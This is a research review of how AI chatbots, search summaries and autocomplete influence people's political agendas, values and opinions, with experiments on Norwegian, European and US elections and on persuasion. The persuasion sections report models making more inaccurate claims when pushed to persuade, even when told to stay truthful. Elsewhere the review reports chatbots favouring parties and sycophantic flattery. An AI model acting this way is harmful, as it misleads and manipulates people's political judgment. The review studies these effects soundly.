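Writing in the same journal in 2026, Stefan Geiß of the Norwegian University of Science and Technology compared how much emphasis chatbots, search engines and news websites put on particular issues, candidates and parties during Norway's 2025 election campaign. With ordinary prompts, the chatbots' emphasis on issues and candidates was very similar to that of the other two. The main difference was that the chatbots gave all the major parties roughly equal attention, while the news media concentrated on the largest.

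When the prompts included personal information, such as the user's occupation or ideology, the chatbots shifted their focus significantly towards issues and parties that fitted the prompt. For example, a nurse who mentioned her job might hear mostly about hospitals, and a fish farmer about the rules for fish farms. That could serve both of them well, but they would come away with different ideas of what the election was about. Personal details made no significant difference in Minici and colleagues' audit, but that audit measured which news outlets the models chose. An assistant could draw on the same outlets for everyone and still pick different issues for different users.

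Geiß also ran a small survey of voters and concluded that chatbots had little impact at the time, because few voters used them and most of those who did wrote conventional prompts. But he warns that users and chatbots could together start a spiral in which people see more and more of what suits their side. Use may also not stay low. In Scotland in 2026, Luxton and colleagues found that 25% of 25- to 34-year-olds had often or very often used generative AI for information about the election.

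If ordinary prompts produce much the same agenda as the press, a voter who relies on a chatbot is no worse informed about the issues than a newspaper reader, but the chatbot and the press may also have the same gaps. In *Chatbot-guided Search delivers Low-Relevance News and can exacerbate Gender Gaps*, Jaidka and Furniturewala compared Google News with a news search built on GPT-4o. When one returned few articles relevant to an issue, the other tended to do so too. The correlation was 0.32, which leaves most of the variation unexplained, so their gaps overlap only in part. Both found less relevant material for low-income countries.

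An older audit covers more countries. In *Evidence of political bias in search engines and language models*, Damião, Almeida and colleagues (2026) sent neutral questions to four search engines and two chatbots in the week before the 2024 European Parliament election and again in the week before that year's US presidential election. They studied the European election in five countries. Nearly all of the about 4,360 queries went to the search engines. The chatbots, Microsoft Copilot and a version of ChatGPT without web access, gave only 205 answers, and their developers have since replaced the models behind them.

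Damião and colleagues counted how often each political camp came up, then compared its share with polls, earlier election results and news coverage. In Europe, Google's results overrepresented the radical right by 30 percentage points relative to polls and 17 points relative to news coverage. ChatGPT also overrepresented the radical right relative to polls and past election results, but not relative to news coverage. This fits the Norwegian finding that chatbots largely pass on the emphasis of the press. The Greens were an exception, getting more attention from the chatbots than most of the benchmarks would predict.

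The US part of the audit also looked at which issues appeared. About 83% of the issues in Google's results mattered more to Republican voters, or 62% with the economy left out. ChatGPT's emphasis was closer to the importance that voters as a whole gave each issue in surveys. The chatbots rarely named a politician or party in their US answers, and they refused some election questions. But they always answered questions such as "What issues should I care the most about during American elections?", readily listing things to base a vote on.

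Counting mentions has limits because a party may be mentioned often but mostly in criticism. Newer models may be less cautious about giving verdicts. In April 2026, researchers at the University of Copenhagen reported that popular chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini, tended to favour certain parties when asked whom the user should vote for.

### What voice-assistant users thought was important

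All of this concerns what assistants output, but *Hey Google, What is in the News?* (2025) looked at users. On each of seven days in October 2021, 352 people in the Netherlands listed, in their own words, the five most important issues facing the country and the five most important in the news. The researchers had grouped them by their main news channel, which was Google Assistant for 112 of them, Facebook for 126, and the website of the public broadcaster NOS for 114.

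Each day, the researchers listed the five issues participants named most often, both in the whole sample and within each group, and checked whether each person's answers were on those lists. They expected NOS users to agree most, because a few editors with similar standards choose what appears on the site. They expected Facebook users to agree least, because everyone's feed is different, and Google Assistant users to fall in between.

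That hypothesis failed, as did most of the predictions about the role of trust and attention. Facebook and NOS users did not differ significantly. Google Assistant users tended to agree least about the country's most important issues, even when compared only with one another. This points towards fragmentation, because users should have agreed more if the assistant had given them all the same narrow agenda.

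This is weak evidence, though. People chose their own channels, so those who asked a speaker for the news may already have had unusual interests. They probably used other sources too. The confidence intervals for the three channels also overlapped. The survey didn't record what Google Assistant told anyone, so low agreement could mean that it gave each user a different agenda, or that it conveyed almost no agenda and people relied on their own concerns.

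The technology was also different. The voice assistants of 2021 mostly picked news outlets and played short items from them, so someone who heard a clip about housing heard a journalist's account of it. Current assistants compose their own answers about what is at stake in a dispute.

### How new weights can change a decision

An assistant could also affect how much each consideration matters to a person, without adding or removing any. Suppose someone is offered a better job in another city, but their partner wants to stay. The person scores taking the job and staying from 0 to 10 on three considerations, and gives each one a weight.

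| Consideration | Take the job | Stay | Weight before | Weight after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Career | 9 | 4 | 40% | 50% |
| Relationship | 3 | 8 | 40% | 30% |
| Enjoying the city | 4 | 6 | 20% | 20% |

The value of an option is the sum of its scores, each multiplied by its weight. With the first set of weights, staying wins:

take the job = (0.4 × 9) + (0.4 × 3) + (0.2 × 4) = 5.6

stay = (0.4 × 4) + (0.4 × 8) + (0.2 × 6) = 6.0

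Now suppose they talk to an assistant that asks several thoughtful questions about their career and only one about their partner. It recommends nothing, and they learn no new facts. But career now weighs 50% and the relationship 30%, and the decision flips:

take the job = (0.5 × 9) + (0.3 × 3) + (0.2 × 4) = 6.2

stay = (0.5 × 4) + (0.3 × 8) + (0.2 × 6) = 5.6

The decision was close, so moving just over 4 percentage points of weight from the relationship to career would have been enough to reverse it. If the person loved their present city and expected to hate the new one, scoring them 10 and 0, staying would start 2 points ahead and the shift would have to exceed 20 percentage points. If one option were better on every consideration, no change of weights could reverse the decision. Leaving a consideration out, as happened with disabled parking in the bus lane example, is the extreme case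 because its weight falls to zero.

The person might not notice the change, since they would still endorse every score in the table.

### A conversation that shifted people's priorities

Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, ran an experiment with 200 US adults to test whether a conversation with an assistant has this sort of effect on values. They preregistered the experiment, recording their questions and planned analyses in advance.

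The experiment had three rounds. In each, participants read a real dilemma from Reddit, wrote at least 30 words of advice, and completed a questionnaire about their own values. One dilemma was about a job offer like the one above. Another was about an 18-year-old with a sports scholarship whose stepfather wanted him to study law to protect the family's reputation. The third was about a 23-year-old who did most of the caring for a younger sibling with a learning disability and had signed a tenancy agreement for a home two hours away. All three involved a conflict between personal interests and obligations to other people, and their order varied between participants.

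AI was involved only in the second round. Three groups of 50 discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini before writing their advice. Another 50 read a fixed text of about 350 words, written with help from the same three models, that restated the considerations already in the dilemma. The conversations lasted at least five messages, unless they reached a ten-minute limit first. The system prompt described the model as a "thinking partner" and told it not to recommend an action or advocate any values. Every conversation opened with the same scripted message asking for the main things worth weighing.

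The questionnaire came from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory of values. Participants read short descriptions of people and rated how similar each person was to them, from 1 to 6. The answers yield scores for four groups of values. Openness to change (such as independence) and self-enhancement (such as achievement and power) make up personal focus. Conservation (such as security and tradition) and self-transcendence (such as care for others) make up social focus. Rahman and colleagues first subtracted each person's average rating, so that people who gave high ratings to everything would not distort the results. They then calculated:

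personal focus = (4 × openness + 3 × self-enhancement) ÷ 7 − (5 × conservation + 5 × self-transcendence) ÷ 10

The multipliers are the numbers of questions on each group of values. A score of zero means personal and social concerns get equal weight. The effect of a conversation is the change in this score from the first round to the second, minus the change among people who read the fixed text.

| Assistant | Effect on personal focus, in points | Effect in SD |
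|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | +0.43 | 0.51 |
| Claude | +0.38 | 0.46 |
| Gemini | +0.31 | 0.37 |

All three effects were statistically significant. The groups started slightly on the social side of zero, and those who talked to an assistant ended on the personal side. The shifts were about as large as those in earlier experiments that tried to change people's values. But with 50 people per group, the margin of error is roughly 0.3 SD either way, so the true effects could be small or quite large.

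Most of the shift came from higher scores for self-enhancement. Raw ratings for self-transcendence, or concern for others, barely changed, but people's ratings in general rose, so self-transcendence fell in relative terms.

The effect was brief. In the third round, which took about six minutes and involved no AI, the differences from the reading group ranged from −0.06 to +0.08 points, and none was significant. This is evidence against one conversation causing a lasting change in values. But people often consult an assistant while they are making up their minds, so even a brief shift can affect what they decide. The third round also used a new dilemma, so it shows that people's general priorities returned to about where they had been, but not whether people would have gone back to their old view of the dilemma they had discussed. A lasting change in how people see a particular issue may matter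 more for epistemic capture than one in their values.

Participants rated all three assistants favourably, and their ratings were not significantly linked to how much their values changed. It is therefore not clear that liking or trusting the assistant less would have protected anyone, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest link.

### Did people become more alike?

The three assistants moved people in nearly the same direction, and each gave similar replies even to people who wrote quite different messages. On a scale where 1 means identical meaning, replies from the same model about the same dilemma had an average similarity of 0.88 to 0.90, compared with 0.49 to 0.56 for the participants' own messages. Some of that gap is expected, because long replies about the same dilemma will overlap.

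Even so, Rahman and colleagues found no sign that participants' advice became more alike or that participants came to rank their values in the same order. Participants reused words and ideas from their own conversation more than from someone else's conversation with the same model about the same dilemma. This suggests that people do adopt words and ideas from an assistant, but that different people adopt different ones.

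Two results may be signs of narrowing. After talking to ChatGPT, people wrote advice that covered a narrower range of ideas, as measured by how close its sentences were to one another in meaning. The results for Claude and Gemini pointed the same way but were not significant, and the effect had disappeared by the third round. The second sign appeared only in the third round, when people who had talked to an assistant varied less than the reading group in how strongly they ranked some values above others, partly because the reading group had become more varied.

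### What the value experiment leaves open

The experiment cannot show that the models' selection of considerations caused the shift. The conversation groups spent longer on the second round, with a median difference of 3.7 minutes, and had to type replies while the others only read. Thinking longer about somebody's job offer or scholarship might itself make personal ambitions more salient. The live assistants could also raise new considerations, while the fixed text added none. A fairer comparison would give both groups the same considerations and the same time.

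Rahman and colleagues suggest that the direction of the shift reflects the values of wealthy Western societies, which earlier studies have found in the output of commercial models. This is plausible, but it rests on those earlier studies. It would be more convincing with evidence that the models' replies in this experiment emphasized personal interests more, and that people who saw more of this emphasis shifted further.

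The researchers also did not score which course of action participants recommended. The conversations changed how people described their values, but it is unknown whether they changed anyone's advice about the job. The reweighting example shows only how that could happen. Participants were advising strangers, and with their own career or relationship at stake, they might have resisted the assistant's emphasis, or talked to it for longer and absorbed more.

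### How to test agenda-setting directly

Researchers could adapt the television experiments of the 1980s by randomly assigning people who already use assistants to versions that differ only in emphasis. When asked about local politics, the first version would start with housing and give it the most space, the second would do the same for public transport, and the third would treat the two equally. All three would use the same accurate facts and give answers of the same length. A fourth group would spend the same amount of time reading the first version's material as an article, to show whether the conversation itself makes a difference.

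Participants would name the most important issues facing their town before and after the experiment. They should answer in their own words, as in the Dutch survey, because a list of options would itself suggest which issues matter. They would also list everything they would want to know before voting on a housing plan. Researchers could then count how many of those considerations came from the assistant.

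The second count matters most for epistemic capture. If people who used the housing version named housing more often but still listed as many considerations of their own as before, the assistant would have set the agenda without displacing those considerations. If people stopped listing their own considerations, and still left them out when discussing the plan with someone else, that would be much closer to capture.

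The experiment should also measure choices. Beyer, Knutsen and Rasch (2014), in *Election Campaigns, Issue Focus and Voting Intentions*, used two survey experiments with Norwegian voters to study whether a change in issue focus affects voting intentions even when preferences stay the same. Participants in the proposed experiment could choose between two candidates, one stronger on housing and the other on transport. If the different versions led to different choices while people's opinions of each candidate's policies stayed the same, the likely reason would be a change in how much weight people gave each issue.

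The timing of measurement is harder to settle. *Explicating the Time Factor in Media Agenda-Setting Research* (2026) points out that agenda-setting takes time, and that many studies still take the delay between coverage and measurement from old guidelines without testing it. Researchers should therefore ask the questions immediately, the next day, and after several weeks of use. An effect that disappeared overnight would resemble the value shift, and a single session would miss one that grew with each week's conversations.

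Such a study would need about 1,570 people in each group, compared with 50 in the value experiment, to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.1 SD. It should also let some participants choose their own questions, because a resident who only asks about bus times might never see the assistant's answers about housing.

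## Do AI summaries and writing suggestions change how people judge an issue?

People can see points an AI system has selected without asking for its view. A summary appears above their search results, or suggested text finishes a sentence in their email, while they are busy with something else. In several large experiments, researchers deliberately slanted such text, and people's opinions moved towards the slant. Most of these experiments measured people's conclusions, but the text people produced in the writing experiments also shows which considerations they used.

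### Summaries of the same search results

*AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (Xu, Dash and colleagues, 2025) reports a preregistered experiment that came close to testing emphasis alone. Each of 2,004 US adults saw a mock search page on one of four disputed health topics: raw milk, fluoride in tap water, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page on a topic had the same twelve results in random order. Four described benefits, four described harms, and four were neutral. One group saw only these results. The other four groups also saw a 100-word AI summary of either the benefits or the harms, placed at the top or in the middle of the page.

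GPT-4o wrote the summaries from the headlines and snippets on the page, so they added no information. The summary of raw milk's benefits listed digestion, allergies, the immune system and nutrition. It left out E. coli and Salmonella, which a search result on the same page mentioned.

Participants then used six-point scales to report their attitude to the food or practice, how likely they were to consume it, and their view of a related policy, such as restricting the sale of raw milk. The table shows the average shift towards the summary's position, compared with the group that saw no summary.

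| Outcome | Benefit summary | Harm summary |
|---|---|---|
| Attitude | 0.38 points (0.25 SD) | 0.40 points (0.27 SD) |
| Intention | 0.15 points (0.09 SD), not significant | 0.35 points (0.21 SD) |
| Policy support | 0.06 points (0.04 SD), not significant | 0.34 points (0.23 SD) |

People who saw a benefit summary and people who saw a harm summary differed in their attitudes by about 0.77 points, or half a standard deviation, although the results below the summaries were the same. The effects on intentions and policy are less certain. Xu and colleagues report that summaries influenced both, but their overall tests also count the gap between the two summary groups. Compared with no summary, a benefit summary had no significant effect on either outcome. Harm summaries seem to have stronger effects, but the difference in strength was not significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that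 warnings persuade better than recommendations.

Summaries at the top of the page changed attitudes more than summaries in the middle did. Position had no significant effect on intentions or policy support.

The experiment had no group with a balanced summary, so it shows what one-sided summaries do but can't separate the effect of leaving some points out from the effect of repeating the others. People spent about as long on the page with a summary as without one, so some of the time they spent on the summary probably came at the expense of the results. That could reduce their exposure to points the summary left out.

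Participants couldn't click on the results, but people seldom open the sources cited in AI summaries anyway. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits to AI Overviews, the summaries that Google puts at the top of many results pages. A bigger difference from ordinary searching was that participants had not chosen the topic. Someone deciding whether to give raw milk to a child might read further.

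### Familiarity, trust and flattery

Benefit summaries had more effect on the attitudes and intentions of people who were less familiar with the topic. They also had more effect on people with higher general trust in AI. For harm summaries, familiarity made no clear difference. Higher trust was associated with larger effects on intentions and policy support, but not on attitudes. Xu and colleagues asked about familiarity and trust only after people had seen the page, so the summary may have influenced those answers.

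*AI-Supported Information Seeking* (2026) reports a preregistered experiment on a lesser-known policy, ranked-choice voting, in which voters put candidates in order of preference. The researchers randomly varied whether the information in an AI-supported search favoured or opposed the system, and whether the tone was neutral or highly sycophantic. The slant strongly affected attitudes, and the sycophantic tone had a smaller, separate effect. People who had come across ranked-choice voting before were less affected by both.

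According to the instructions for a very similar experiment at Syracuse University, participants chat for three to five exchanges with an assistant that retrieves from a collection of sources either favouring or opposing ranked-choice voting. Such an assistant could report its sources faithfully and still give a one-sided account.

The health and voting experiments produced different results on trust. In the voting experiment, prior trust in AI made people less susceptible to slanted information, but belief in the "machine heuristic", a rule of thumb that machines are more objective or accurate than people, made them more susceptible. A speculative explanation is that some people trust AI because they use it often and know its faults, while people who assume that a machine has no opinions don't look for any. The two teams may also have measured different things. Prior knowledge seems to protect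 people more reliably, although in the health experiment it helped only against benefit summaries. This fits the mathematical result of Banchio and colleagues that hiding an option fails when users already know roughly what it is worth.

Sycophantic AI advice can move people away from their initial leaning. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann) studied 1,500 participants in 30 decision settings. The model flattered users and offered a disproportionate share of considerations that supported their initial leaning. Its advice still moved them away from that leaning on average, which the vast majority of surveyed experts had failed to predict. Participants may have already known the reasons for their own side and so learned more from even a few opposing ones.

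### Suggestions in the middle of a sentence

Autocomplete puts its text into the user's own sentence, whereas a search summary stays visibly separate. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 US adults to write at least five sentences on whether social media is good for society. A control group wrote without help. The others had a writing assistant based on GPT-3, which suggested a continuation about 1.5 seconds after they stopped typing. One version of the assistant suggested text in favour of social media, and the other suggested text critical of it.

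Participants who used the favourable assistant argued that social media is good in 45% of their sentences, compared with 28% in the control group. In a survey afterwards, 45% of them said social media was good for society, against 35% of the control group, a shift of 0.22 SD. The critical assistant moved opinion the other way by 0.19 SD. Haste explains part of the effect on the essays, since people who finished in under 160 seconds wrote the most slanted ones. But the difference was still clear among people who took four to six minutes.

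Jakesch and colleagues asked participants about their prior opinions only after the writing task, because they worried that people who stated an opinion beforehand would feel committed to it. Even these recalled opinions differed between the groups by 0.14 SD, apparently because the writing session had influenced participants' memories. Misremembering an earlier opinion makes it harder to notice that it has changed.

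Members of the same team, now led by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University, published a larger study in *Science Advances* in March 2026. Its two experiments had 2,582 participants in total (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay on standardised testing in education. Some wrote unaided. Others received suggestions of about 24 words from GPT-3.5, all in favour of testing, which they could accept with the tab key. A third group read a fixed list of the AI's arguments before writing. On a five-point scale, people who received suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote unaided. They also moved more than those who read the list.

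The shift occurred even among the roughly 30% of autocomplete users who accepted none of the suggested words. These users chose to refuse the suggestions, so they are not a random group. But in the 2023 experiment, people who disagreed with the assistant accepted fewer suggestions. If that was also true here, the users who refused everything would have started further from the AI's position, and the comparison would understate the effect on them.

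The second experiment measured 1,097 people's opinions weeks before they wrote, so it did not have to rely on their memory. Participants wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people with felony convictions, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The assistant used GPT-4 and leaned liberal or conservative depending on the topic. For example, when someone began an essay on the death penalty with "In my view", it suggested that the punishment should be illegal because it violates the US Constitution's ban on cruel and unusual punishment. The opinions of people with the assistant moved towards the AI's position, while those of the control group did not.

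### Unnoticed bias and failed warnings

About three-quarters of participants who had AI support in the 2026 study called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced their thinking or their arguments. The wording of the question may make participants seem less aware of the bias than they were, because a person can find a suggestion reasonable while knowing that it gives only one side.

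When the assistant in the 2023 experiment contradicted participants' opinion, 30% of them disagreed that its suggestions were balanced and reasonable, compared with 10% when it supported their opinion. People who already share a slant are therefore the least likely to notice it, and they also accept the most suggestions.

Williams-Ceci and colleagues expected that pointing out the bias would help, as similar measures have against misinformation. In the second experiment, they warned some participants about the bias before the task and told others immediately afterwards. Neither measure reduced the shift. "Nothing helped," co-author Mor Naaman, a Cornell professor, said in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just change how you write*. The experiment divided about 1,100 people among several groups, so it could have missed a small benefit, but it should have shown a difference if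 a warning had removed most of the effect.

Knowing about bias can change how people respond to a chatbot. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, people who received the stronger of two treatments portraying a model as biased were 0.31 SD less likely to call it persuasive afterwards. A suspicious user can discount a chatbot's claims because they clearly come from the chatbot, whereas someone writing with autocomplete would have to discount sentences in their own essay.

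### What people ended up writing about

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) reanalyzed the 2023 experiment to find out whether the suggestions changed the topics people wrote about as well as their verdicts. They sorted the suggestions and essays from 1,291 sessions into 20 topics, such as loneliness, news and global connections. They also interviewed 19 new participants, who wrote with a slanted assistant and then watched a replay of their session.

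Compared with people who wrote unaided, users of the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, and users of the favourable one wrote more about global connections, friends and family. Addiction and distraction made up 18.6% of the critical assistant's suggestions and 14.5% of the text in its users' essays. Participants wrote about half of that text themselves.

Bhat and colleagues found that seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds that a person would write about it by 3.97. When they excluded text people had accepted from the assistant, the odds were still 1.65 times as high. Suppose 20% of people would mention loneliness without seeing a suggestion about it, which is odds of 1 to 4. Multiplying those odds by 3.97 raises the share to about 50%, and multiplying by 1.65 raises it to about 29%.

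These two figures probably overstate the assistant's influence, because it continued whatever people had typed. A parent who wrote that their daughter never puts her phone down would likely get a suggestion about addiction, but the parent had already raised the topic. The comparison between the favourable, critical and unaided groups does not have this problem, because people were randomly assigned to them.

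The interviews suggest how the topics carried over. Participants usually began with their own memories and examples, but when a suggestion appeared while they were thinking, they stopped to read it and asked themselves whether they agreed. One participant typed fast to keep the suggestions from appearing. Reading them took time. According to the logs, people took about 31% of their text from the assistant on average but finished only about 7.5% sooner.

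Participants could accept a suggestion without strongly agreeing with it. One person had meant to write mostly about the positives of social media, but accepted critical suggestions about fake news and harassment because they "weren't wrong". Another deleted "overall" from the suggestion "overall, social media is good for society", which softened the claim but kept it. Two participants who disliked their assistant's suggestions wrote rebuttals, so the assistant still influenced what they discussed. Participants said they felt in control because they could reject or edit anything, but Bhat and colleagues point out that they could not choose which ideas the assistant would show them.

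Of these experiments, this one comes closest to epistemic capture, since the suggestions changed the considerations in people's essays as well as their conclusions. But the essays were only about 110 words long, so writers may have left out considerations they still had in mind. The researchers didn't ask participants to list every consideration they could think of, either then or a week later. Naaman told Science News that he uses AI only after writing down his own thoughts.

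### Why a suggestion might change someone's mind

Suppose a shopkeeper is writing to the council about a bus lane. She types "I am worried about", and autocomplete suggests "losing customers who come by car". An hour later she is more opposed to the bus lane than she was that morning, which could have several causes.

She may have learned something, if she had not thought of those customers before. New information cannot be the whole explanation in the experiments, because autocomplete shifted people's opinions more than a list of the AI's arguments did. The search summaries also repeated what was already on the page, though a participant who skimmed the results might have first seen a point in the summary. Jakesch and colleagues give another reason to doubt that new information explains the effect, which is that good arguments should convince people gradually, yet the essays were slanted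 from the first sentence. That reason is weaker than it looks, because a person can accept a slanted suggestion for the first sentence before being convinced of anything.

She may also have mistaken the assistant's idea for her own. This would explain why people deny being influenced, but they might also deny it because they didn't notice the suggestion's slant or don't want to admit that software changed their mind. A better test would be to show people their essays the next day and ask which points the assistant supplied.

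Writing an argument could also change the writer's opinion. Williams-Ceci gave Dolan three possible explanations. People may adjust their opinion to avoid the discomfort of having written something they don't believe, they may infer what they think from what they wrote, or writing may leave one side's arguments fresher in their memory. These explanations could apply even to people who accepted no suggestions, since they may still have written about the suggested topics in their own words. But attitudes also shifted in the search experiment, which involved no writing, so some effect can occur without it.

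The last possible explanation is the fluency of the assistant's prose. Several interviewees admired it, and one took the vocabulary as a sign that the writer was learned and had researched the topic. One or two began to accept suggestions without reading them to the end. These experiments did not vary the quality of the prose, so they cannot show how much it contributed. Researchers could test this by offering the same arguments in polished and clumsy versions.

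The comparison with the static list leaves several explanations open, because autocomplete differs from a list in more than one way. It appears repeatedly, interrupts the writer, and fits the sentence they are writing. Williams-Ceci says the experiments were not designed to identify a single mechanism.

### A slant that the researchers put there

In all the search-summary and autocomplete experiments described so far, the researchers chose the slant. The results show that people are susceptible to slanted text, but not whether the products people use are slanted, or by how much. Finding that out requires measuring those products' own output, such as the posts they edit for users.

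In their 2023 experiment, Jakesch and colleagues found that an instruction at the start did not keep GPT-3's suggestions on the intended side when participants argued strongly for the opposite view. They therefore inserted a hidden reminder before the last sentence each person had written. Without such a reminder, autocomplete might mostly extend opinions that writers already hold. It could still narrow the range of points they consider, but it would not move everyone in one direction.

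In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested how summaries of two twentieth-century events, including the Seattle General Strike of 1919, affected readers' opinions. GPT-4o wrote some of the summaries without any instruction to take a side. Among the 1,912 participants, those who read these default summaries gave more liberal opinions than those who read Wikipedia entries, according to Digital Watch's *How AI training data is influencing what users believe*. In AlphaGalileo's *AI's hidden bias*, Karell describes the effects as modest and says that accurate answers can influence opinion even when nobody has asked the chatbot to persuade. However, the study compared GPT-4o with Wikipedia, whose editors have their own habits in choosing what to include.

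## How far can a conversation with an AI change an opinion?

When researchers instruct a model to persuade people, a conversation of about ten minutes typically moves participants' answers by 2 to 16 points on a 100-point scale. Most of that shift fades within months. These experiments are much larger than the ones on salience, but they measure people's positions rather than the considerations behind them. They are still relevant because the leading explanation for the models' success is that they supply many facts.

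### The standard experiment

Most of the studies follow the same steps.

1. Participants rate how far they agree with a statement, such as "The government should build more reservoirs", from 0 to 100.
2. The researchers randomly assign them to a treatment group or a control group.
3. People in the treatment group exchange several messages with a model that has instructions to argue for a particular position. People in the control group chat about something non-political or have no conversation.
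4. Everyone rates the same statement again.

effect = average final rating in the treatment group − average final rating in the control group

Suppose both groups start at 50, the treatment group ends at 61 and the control group at 52. The effect is 9 points. Without a control group, the researchers would have reported 11, which includes the small drift in people's answers that happens even when nobody tries to persuade them. The first rating makes the estimate more precise and shows who initially opposed the statement. The effect is an average change in ratings, not the percentage of people who changed sides. Everyone might have moved slightly, or a few people might have moved a long way.

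### Training and prompts matter more than personal details

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) reports the largest set of these experiments. In them, 42,357 UK adults talked to 19 models about 707 political issues, giving 76,977 responses. Participants could stop after two exchanges and still get paid, but they stayed for an average of seven exchanges and nine minutes.

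Reading a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more. The researchers then varied the model, its training and its instructions to see what made it more persuasive.

| Change | Gain in persuasive effect, in points |
|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing power in training | 1.6 |
| GPT-4o from March 2025 instead of August 2024 | 3.5 |
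| Picking the most persuasive of several draft replies (open models) | 2.3 |
| The same method with commercial models | 0.6 |
| An instruction to use facts and evidence, instead of just "be as persuasive as you can" | 2.3 |
| Giving the model information about the user | 0.4 |

The two versions of GPT-4o were about the same size and differed mainly in post-training, the refinement that follows a model's initial training on text. OpenAI's changes between the two releases therefore increased the model's persuasiveness by more than the 3.2 points the researchers would expect from a hundredfold increase in computing power. Nothing suggests that OpenAI set out to make the model more persuasive.

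The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's opinion. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the participant saw only the one predicted to be most persuasive. This made a Llama model with 8 billion parameters about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. A campaign group with a modest budget could do the same, and any safeguards that the big AI companies build into their own products would not stop it.

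Personal information did little to make the models more persuasive. They received people's initial ratings and written reasons, and in some experiments also their age, gender, ideology and party, but no method of using this information added more than a point. A persuader could therefore give everyone much the same argument and lose very little, which is closer to the simplest form of epistemic capture than to a filter bubble.

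### More facts, fewer of them accurate

Hackenburg and colleagues also told the models to use different strategies, including telling stories, appealing to the user's moral values, and drawing out the user's views before arguing. The instruction to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for the basic instruction. Appealing to moral values and drawing out the user's views first both did worse than the basic instruction.

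The researchers then counted the checkable claims in each conversation. Across the strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between all the experimental conditions, and 75% among models with commercial post-training.

An automated fact-checker, whose ratings agreed well with those of professionals, rated 81% of the claims overall as more accurate than not. But instructing the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to use facts lowered its share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. David Rand of Cornell University, a senior author, said in Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion* that a model that runs out of accurate evidence "has to start grasping at straws".

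The false claims seem to be a by-product of this pressure to supply more material. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but did not become more persuasive. A few false claims would probably persuade people less than many true ones.

Combining the most effective model, training and instructions would shift opinions by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.1 among people who disagreed at the start. The models made an average of 22.5 checkable claims in each of those conversations, and 30% of the claims were inaccurate.

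### Elections and advertisements

*Persuading Voters Using Human-Artificial Intelligence Dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), a companion study in *Nature*, tested persuasion during real election campaigns. About two months before the 2024 US presidential election, more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the chatbot's candidate rose by around 2 to 3 points out of 100, according to *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025). *AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards Trump.

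The effects were larger in other votes. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved voters on the opposing side by about 10 points before those countries' 2025 elections. The largest shift was among about 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. One plausible reason is that few Americans still had an open mind about Trump by the autumn of 2024, while many people in Massachusetts had probably never thought much about psychedelics. People who knew less about politics were also easier to persuade.

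Facts mattered here too, since the chatbots became much less persuasive when the researchers prevented them from using any. In all three countries, the chatbots that supported right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those that supported left-leaning ones, although the researchers had told them to stay truthful.

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Conversations with AI chatbots can significantly influence the direction of the vote*, the computer scientist Daniel Gayo Avello says results might differ in a real campaign because the participants were volunteers who knew they were talking to an AI, and because nobody recorded how they voted. Walter Quattrociocchi, also a computer scientist, argues on the same page that the estimates are probably too low, because real exposure to AI is continuous and people often don't realise they are reading its output. Suspicion can weaken the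 effect, as it did in DiGiuseppe and Robison's (2026) experiment on perceived political bias.

Waldron reports that the pro-Harris effect was roughly four times that of advertisements tested in 2016 and 2020, but this compares different people in different years. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested chatbots and videos in the same experiment in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. Some participants watched a 30- to 60-second video in which a person argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. Others chatted about the issue with one of four models. The video increased the share of people in favour by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots by 20.3 on average. The chatbots also beat an advertisement on the minimum wage, but the advertisement's figure came from an earlier study because a technical fault had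 replaced the video with a blank page.

These numbers look bigger than the British ones partly because Chen and colleagues counted a person who moved from indifference to mild agreement as a full convert. The chatbots could also argue at greater length, using a median of 614 words, while a speaker says perhaps 150 words in a minute. The experiment shows that a chat persuades more than an advertisement, but a campaign could get people to watch the advertisement far more easily.

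In total, Chen and colleagues tested seven models on 19,145 people. In their second experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 percentage points) and Grok 4 the smallest (11.8), with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 in between. They also tried the instruction that had worked best in the *Science* experiments, but it didn't increase the effect overall. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect rose from 17.4 to 20.3 points, but GPT-5's fell from 20.4 to 11.0. Conversations that relied more on named sources and numbers were no more persuasive than others. Shifts were larger in conversations where the model urged people to do something, such as sign a petition.

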